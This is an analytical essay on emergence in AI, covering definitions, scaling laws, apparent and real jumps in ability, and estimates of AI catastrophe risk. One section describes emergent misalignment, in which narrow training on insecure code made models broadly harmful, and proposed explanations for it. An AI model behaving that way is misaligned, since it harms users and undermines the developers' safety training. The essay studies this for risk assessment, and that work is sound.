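In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out everything built from them. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and scientists need new concepts to understand them. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, for 30 years before anyone explained it. In the Game of Life, patterns called gliders move across the grid, although the cells themselves stay in place and the rules don't mention gliders.

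*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) defines an emergent property solely by this kind of novelty, as one that the system has and its individual parts lack. Novelty alone does not make a property unpredictable. For example, a glider in Conway's Game of Life moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps it will have moved a million cells, if nothing gets in its way.

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the system's rules and outside conditions, such as the starting state, is by simulation. His example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, which spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to tell whether it will grow forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau considers the need for simulation a fact about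 the system, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. He admits he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible.

Weakly emergent properties can still have probabilities. Bedau considers whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider. For most patterns, people have to run the game to find out, but they can estimate the probability by running many patterns and counting how many produce one, as with the simulated power grid. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the demons loose*, argues more generally that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only at the greatest possible precision.

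In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from lower-level truths, even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a similar 1925 definition by C. D. Broad, who added that the parts still completely determine such properties. Nothing in the Game of Life is strongly emergent, because the state of every cell at each later step follows from the rules and the starting pattern. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case in nature. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that scientists need it.

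Chalmers also writes of weak emergence, but he means something unexpected given the lower-level rules. A glider is weakly emergent in his sense, but the flight of a lone glider is not in Bedau's, because people can work it out without a long simulation. In an older note that he attached to the essay, Chalmers called emergence a psychological property, because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. One person may therefore use "weak emergence" to describe a system while another uses it to describe what the system's observers expected.

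In complexity science, a system shows emergence when it gains a compact higher-level description that predicts well without the details. In the Game of Life, a glider's position, direction and current shape are enough to predict its path without tracking individual cells. People have designed logic gates in the game by treating streams of gliders as signals. Engineers similarly use water's pressure and density to calculate how it flows, ignoring the molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argue that almost all cellular automata have a coarser description of this kind at a large enough scale, although some are too trivial to be useful.

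Researchers often cannot build the compact description from the parts, and prediction may become easy only after they have observed the whole system. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that a model built up from the individual cells failed to predict emergent properties of the Game of Life. Simple models of large-scale averages could predict them, but only after he had fitted the models to simulation results.

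In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain combines the two ideas. She counts a property as weakly emergent only if it cannot be derived without simulation and the states of the whole system have a compressed description. This excludes systems that are merely hard to work out.

### A stricter test for AI

Most AI researchers have used the word more loosely. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined the emergent abilities of large language models as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that abrupt or surprising improvement is not emergence in any technical sense. They would reserve the word for cases where a network succeeds because it has formed a new, simplified representation of the problem. People could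 then use that representation to explain the network's behaviour without tracking its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

One of their examples is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and a model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A network could score well by storing the answers for many of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, or by learning to add digits and carry, which takes only a few rules. Only the carrying procedure would be emergent in the strict sense. The test score alone does not show which method a network uses, so researchers would have to look inside it, or at least try it on longer numbers.

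Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them are met. The evidence in the table comes from studies they cite as promising.

| Condition | Meaning | Possible evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind leads to a new organisation with a simpler description | A language model's errors fell as it acquired an internal structure for syntax |
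| Criticality | The system changes rapidly to a new organisation as one variable passes a threshold | A network's weights took on a different statistical pattern just as its error peaked |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal model of its data | A model trained only on moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding many cases | Some networks developed units for abstract features |
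| Generalization | Abilities gained on one task work on different tasks | Language models predicted how numerical systems would develop, without extra training |

They consider most of this evidence incomplete. In the Othello case, for instance, another study suggested that the board representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used the representation to choose legal moves.

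Emergence comes in two kinds, and the kind attributed to language models requires stronger proof. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structure from a complex environment. Because training adjusts each weight to fit vast amounts of human text, a model's complex output may simply reflect its complex input. A sudden improvement is not enough to show emergence either. A program that lacks one essential line may give no right answers until a programmer adds it, and Krakauer and colleagues would not call the resulting jump emergent.

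Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this stricter standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They ask whether a simple internal mechanism accompanies an ability, whether altering the mechanism changes the ability, and whether the mechanism explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Researchers have begun to answer these questions for a few abilities, but have not tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed.

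In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík says he thinks these abilities are genuinely emergent. The ability to recognise cats, for example, belongs to a whole network rather than to any single neuron, and he considers it practically impossible to predict from the neurons when such an ability will appear. He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights. The cat example meets McKenzie's definition of emergence because the network has an ability its neurons lack. Krakauer and colleagues, who take Anderson's "more is different" to refer to simpler high-level descriptions, would also want evidence that the network has formed such a description. The sensitivity to starting weights is like chaos and has similar limits as an argument against prediction,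 since developers who retrain a network from new random weights often get similar overall accuracy, even if the individual mistakes differ.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot turn its method for one problem into a method for another. They wrote that a gifted mathematician is more than a vast collection of calculators. They define intelligence as using compact concepts to solve many kinds of problem quickly and with little effort, or doing "more with less". Physicists, for example, used the inverse-square law for gravity and then, by analogy, for electric forces and sound. In 2025, they held that language models had at best shown emergent capability.

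Results from late 2026 weaken the comparison with calculators. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had also found the core algorithm for a refutation, with no human input. AI systems have improved quickly on unfamiliar puzzles too. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced its reasoning test in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

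Stored answers cannot explain how a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before. Krakauer and colleagues could still reply that intelligence, as they define it, requires economy, and that right answers are not evidence of economy. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which slightly supports this reply. But economy matters less to a safety planner than to a theorist of intelligence, because a system can do harm even if its methods are clumsy.

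### How people use the word about AI

In AI research, "emergent" most often means that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a claim about a particular series of models and a particular measurement, which researchers should test before accepting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main dispute, over whether some jumps disappear when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones. Whether a jump appears therefore depends on both the model and how it is measured. Wei and colleagues also require that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating, which depends on the observer. An ability could therefore stop being emergent if someone found a better forecasting method, even if the model stayed the same.

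Other writers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Language models learn to predict the next word, for example, yet some can reason by analogy. Whether an ability is emergent in this sense depends on the system and how it was trained, although people who have not seen the training data may be unable to check. Such an ability need not be surprising. A developer might well expect a model to translate between two languages that are both common in its training text, even without training in translation.

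Sometimes "emergent" means only that the behaviour surprised people. Surprise depends entirely on what the observer knows, and McKenzie notes that one person may be surprised when another is not.

The word also describes patterns across many interacting AI agents. Berti and colleagues report that groups of agents can settle on shared conventions without instructions, and that a minority can sometimes shift the whole group. This use is the closest to what *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) calls the original sense, in which many simple parts produce order through local interaction, without outside coordination. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that such behaviour is difficult to predict from studying each AI system alone. Even so, someone who has studied many groups might be able to predict that a new group will settle on a convention,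 but not which one.

Finally, researchers use "emergent misalignment" to describe cases where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in many other situations. The spread of harmful behavior is a property of the model, but "emergent" here mostly means that the researchers neither intended nor expected it. Developers who know about the effect can test for it, so it need not surprise them.

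### From emergence to missing probabilities

A common argument against planning by risk has four steps:

1. AI abilities are emergent.
2. What is emergent is unpredictable.
3. What is unpredictable has no probability.
4. Planning by risk therefore fails for AI.

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 argument by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that unpredictable emergence is a safety problem because dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes some AI harms as unknown, possibly inconceivable, and their probability as unquantifiable.

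The first two steps seem convincing together only if "emergent" changes its meaning between them.

| Sense of "emergent" | Does it apply to AI abilities? | Does it make them unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| New in the whole (Anderson) | Yes, since no single artificial neuron can translate a sentence | No |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Probably, for many abilities | Only without running the system, and people can still measure frequencies |
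| Not deducible even in principle (Chalmers) | There is no good evidence that it does | Yes, for anyone reasoning from the parts alone |
| Compact higher-level description (complexity science) | Perhaps, for the few abilities that researchers have examined closely | No, it makes prediction easier |
| Sudden jump with scale | Yes, for some abilities and some ways of scoring them | Only for people who rely on simple extrapolation |
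| Surprising to observers | Often | Only for those observers, at that time |

People readily accept that AI abilities are emergent because they take the word to mean novelty, sudden jumps or surprise. The claim that emergent things are unpredictable is true without qualification only for strong emergence. A language model's program, weights, input and any random numbers determine its output. If an AI system were conscious, its consciousness might be strongly emergent on Chalmers's view, but its ability to write code or find security flaws would not be.

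Emergence in the complexity-science sense helps planners. If a tester finds that a network has learned the procedure for carrying digits, they can predict that it will handle sums it has never seen, whereas they would have to check stored answers one by one. *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (2012) similarly argues that a computer model can be unpredictable in its details and still predictable at the emergent level.

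Unpredictability also doesn't imply that an event has no probability. The result of throwing a fair die is unpredictable, but the probability of each result is known. To show that an event has no justified probability, a critic must show that people lack a trusted model, a relevant record, and any way to run the system often enough to produce such a record.

### A better version of the argument

The argument is stronger without the word "emergence". It can start from the claim that, for some AI abilities and behaviours, nobody has a theory, a simulation or a record that reliably connects what developers can measure beforehand with what a system will later do. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) supports part of this claim, noting that no systematic mathematical theory yet predicts which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale. If people also lack useful simulations and records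 for an ability, they face ambiguity, meaning that they cannot justify a single probability that the next model will have it.

For general-purpose systems, the list of possible outcomes is also incomplete, which adds radical uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts the most advanced AI with fields such as medicines and workplace safety, where regulators generally know which harms to look for and have established models of how frequent and severe they are. A plan that covers only listed harms and justified probabilities will therefore miss some of the harms AI could cause.

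The history of physics gives a reason to expect such gaps to last. McKenzie writes that experimenters discovered most new states of matter before theorists had predicted them, even though the theorists knew the laws that the particles obeyed. In the few exceptions he lists, theorists worked from simplified models rather than a full microscopic description of a particular material. Schmickl likewise had to see the results of his simulations before his large-scale models worked. Compact descriptions make prediction easier, but a safety planner needs them before a phenomenon appears, and people often find them only afterward.

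This argument supports a narrower conclusion than the original one, because it applies only to particular abilities. Planners can still calculate risk wherever they have a good record or a tested model. Many of the uncertain cases are also ambiguous rather than wholly unforeseen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* classifies emergent behaviours and jumps in ability as known unknowns, because people can expect them from past trends without knowing their exact form. For example, planners can list "the next model can break into a well-defended network" as an outcome and test for it, even if they disagree about its probability.

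Weak emergence also allows testing. If a developer can learn what a model can do only by training and running it, the developer can still do both before releasing it. But some dangers may arise during training or testing, and no test can reproduce everything that millions of users and other AI systems will do with the model. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that depend on interactions after release than for abilities that a developer can measure in the finished model.

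## How far new AI abilities and behaviours can be predicted

Developers can often forecast a new language model's average prediction error before they train it, but its abilities and behaviour are much harder to forecast.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability, including "chocolate". Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69.

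A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. Developers fit the curve to the models they have and extend it to predict the loss of larger ones. A simple version is L = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of weights, *c* is a constant and α is a small negative number. If α is −0.05, a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 11 per cent lower. If abilities improved as smoothly as the loss, developers could forecast them in much the same way.

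### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which a model's abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. The GPT-3 and LaMDA model families scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then jumped at 13 billion weights for GPT-3 but only at 68 billion for LaMDA, so the size needed to do arithmetic differed between families. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

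Experts can also misjudge why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, later did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the scoring method could create some of the jumps in test scores. On six tasks, larger models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities, even while their test scores stayed near chance. But nobody could use this trend to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

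In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way answers were scored explained most of the sudden jumps in models' measured abilities. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

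| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would have about a nine in ten chance of getting every question wrong, and so would seem to lack the ability. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues conceded is not true of real tokens, but it roughly reproduced the published curves.

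"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. In GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jumps disappeared when the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a strict enough score.

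Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, claimed in a heading about the work that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable. The experiments do not support so strong a claim, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from models that already existed. A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to predict in advance.

Berti and colleagues criticize the evidence. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting digits may not measure skill at arithmetic. They also object to the strict definition of a jump in the BIG-Bench analysis, which required a score of more than 100 on an index of abruptness. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models of increasing size would produce only 8.5 on that index.

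For a safety planner, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one. Suppose a break-in to a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If an AI system's success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate for the whole break-in rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Planners who count only completed break-ins will be surprised by this rise, but they could predict it if they knew the steps and measured each one, as long as failures at different steps are roughly independent.

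### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps in ability remain even when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Across 12 sets of tasks, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had read.

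On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with smoother scores. The probability that models assigned to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold.

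A squared-error score improved before the threshold, but this does not by itself support Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because the score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average squared error of 1.5. If it learns only to spread its confidence evenly, the error falls to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

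The threshold is useful to a developer who already knows it. Du and colleagues found it because they trained three models long enough to pass it. Their 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the four sets. A developer who had trained only those 28 could not have told from the test scores that improvement was near.

Berti and colleagues report further evidence that some jumps are real. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share it learned them, and the change was still sharp when measured by loss. Berti and colleagues also cite Elhady and colleagues, who found that two models had matching losses but very different abilities after training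 that shifted the kind of text they saw. So the rule that equal loss means equal ability may hold only while developers keep the training text much the same.

### How often the curves hold

Some researchers try to predict test scores by fitting a second curve, called a downstream scaling law, that relates the loss to the score on a particular task. A common form is score = *a* × exp(*c* × L) + *b*, where L is the loss and the researcher estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from small models. People are more likely to remember the tasks on which the method worked, so published examples can give too favourable an impression of it.

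Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted 46 tasks from an earlier project by how models' scores changed with scale. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

The curves also depended on choices that seem minor. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks used in two separate projects. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the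 other. The two projects differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one project and one family of curves, so it is not the probability that a forecast for the next large model will succeed. Some of the other 28 tasks might be predictable with a better curve, and Lourie and colleagues expect that techniques may improve. Testing a wider range of models may also reveal a trend. One reading test seemed to have no trend in one of the projects because that project's models had similar losses, but a trend appeared in the other project, where losses varied more. A developer who wants to rely on a curve to predict a dangerous ability therefore needs evidence that the curve has worked for that ability in models trained by a similar method.

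### The same model, trained many times

The studies of jumps mostly trained one model of each size. Training involves chance, because a developer starts with random weights and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed fixes these choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 or 250 seeds at each size and looked at the spread of results.

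One task was addition. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, because some training runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

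This misleads someone who trains one model of each size. Suppose, for example, that a run scores 90 per cent if it learns the task and 5 per cent if it does not.

| Model | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Scores in one possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 48% | 5% |
| Large | 80% | 73% | 90% |
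| Largest | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A developer who has only the single runs in the last column sees nothing happen for three sizes and then a jump of 85 points, though the average never rises by more than about 26 points from one size to the next. Another developer with different seeds might see the jump one size earlier. If the runs are independent, about 72 per cent of such series contain one clean jump. In about 27 per cent, the ability appears, disappears at a larger size and may then return, which could explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found.

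The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each addition by the loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously, so they do not come from harsh scoring. There was also a minimum size. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once a model had enough layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so people who see a leap may be wrong to conclude that smaller models cannot do the task.

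Repeating the full training of a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead replaced part of the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with random weights. They then retrained each model from 80 seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the versions with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it could not answer in the required format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The versions with 1.5 billion weights all did about as well as guessing or better. This is evidence of clusters in a real language model, but mostly for learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is very different from learning to find security flaws.

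Berti and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models on a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of its 12 tests. Abilities could still have jumped within each developer's models, because the jumps would come at different model sizes and averaging across developers would smooth them out.

### Random timing within a run

An ability can also appear at a random moment during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of digits that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but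 some of the smaller models never did. The moment of learning varied from seed to seed but came earlier, on average, in larger models.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Just before a model acquired the ability, the relevant attention was spread almost evenly over the text. Just afterwards, some attention units, called heads, focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version of a model into the earlier one, which could then do most of what the later version could.

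They also trained small models on artificial problems in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time a model found one of the right sets of inputs. When Baherwani and colleagues steered attention towards the right inputs from the start, the models learned smoothly and almost at once. The models already had the capacity to solve the problem, and most of the delay came from learning which inputs to attend to.

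This may offer an early warning, since developers could look for the pattern before training ends. But they would have to know which pattern to look for, and Baherwani and colleagues identified theirs by comparing versions from before and after the jump. Their tasks were also very simple, and their largest model was tiny by current standards. Another kind of network learned one of the artificial tasks about ten times as efficiently, so a change of design could make an ability appear earlier.

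With enough training runs, researchers can estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have a particular ability. In the terms used for the urn and the coin, this turns an ambiguous case into a calculable risk. A leading developer can rarely do this for its newest model, because it cannot afford to train it many times. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of producing an ability, the developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Otherwise, it has to estimate the probability from smaller models and hope that the trend continues.

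### Abilities nobody has tested

Each of these experiments began with researchers choosing an ability to test. Zhao and colleagues, for example, could estimate the chance that a model would learn to add long numbers because they had chosen to test addition. Wei notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have already emerged, because nobody has tested every possible task. Adding more seeds to an experiment does not reveal abilities that the experiment doesn't test.

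Even an ability on the list may go undetected until someone finds the right method to bring it out. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, this helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more. A tester working before anyone had tried it would have underestimated how well those models could solve such problems. Another technique, further training on written instructions, made models with 8 billion weights or fewer perform worse and models with about 100 billion perform better, though other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. A low score shows that a model failed with the methods the tester used, and someone may invent a better method after the model's release.

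### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour can be harder to predict than ability, because testers may not think to check for changes in it. In a 2025 study, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained several chat models on the narrow task of answering coding requests with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the retrained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways when asked about other topics. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original almost never did.

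Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither produced the broad change. The teaching examples matter most for prediction because they show that flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A developer who screened training data only for security flaws would have flagged both insecure datasets without learning which was harmful, and would have missed the harmful one without that screening.

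There is some evidence that experts would not have foreseen the result. Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers generally found the real results very surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people would say they had expected the result. Listing a possible outcome may not be enough to predict it, since researchers who read a description of this one still thought it unlikely.

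Researchers have proposed different explanations since then. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is associated with toxic characters in text. They concluded that training on bad advice or bad code strengthens this pattern, so the model acts like such a character elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that the training erodes the model's earlier safety training. The controls fit the first explanation more easily. Someone who writes flawed code for a class is not behaving maliciously, and if any narrow training eroded a model's safety training, we might expect training on secure code to do so too.

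To measure the effect, developers can retrain a model on a suspect set of data, ask it a fixed set of questions and calculate the rate of harmful answers for that model and those questions. Berti and colleagues report that even small amounts of contaminated data can cause broad misalignment, so ordinary training data is worth testing this way too. But the rate is little help in predicting the next unexpected effect of training, because nobody yet knows what to count.

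### A trend that changed in 2026

The loss itself was supposed to be predictable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use loss as a common measure of progress, and published figures for the company's own models from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of training.

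From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, this means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and at a rate of about 17 per cent a year after it. A straight line fitted in January 2026 would have been based on more than three years of data and would still have missed most of the improvement that followed.

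Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In the simple formula for the loss, a developer must multiply the model's size again for each further cut of the same proportion, so steady growth in resources gives smaller and smaller absolute gains. But a scaling law describes what happens at a given size or amount of computation, not how fast a company will increase its spending or improve its methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation in place of dates. Without such a chart, outsiders can't tell whether progress departed from the old curve or OpenAI moved along it faster.

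In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the fast decline in loss. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to beat this one. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the fast decline continues for another year or two, this explanation will look poor.

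The measurements could also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small. The post says this is unlikely to explain the change. It adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1 and 1.25. But the change in tokenisation came in 2024, so it can't easily account for a break in 2026.

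Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss would leave much about its abilities uncertain. According to the same blog, GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but differed little from it in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

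Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed equally well, but they trained those models on the same text and tested them without any reinforcement learning. Developers now apply reinforcement learning before releasing a model, and they cannot tell from the loss how much it will improve performance.

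## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what future systems can do and on how developers, governments and users respond, so it is harder to estimate than the abilities of the next model. Many people have given estimates, which range from almost zero to above 90 per cent.

### The spread of estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate exercise so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts on particular dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them and tried to persuade one another.

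The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, with a quarter of them at 1 per cent or more and a quarter close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked on the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

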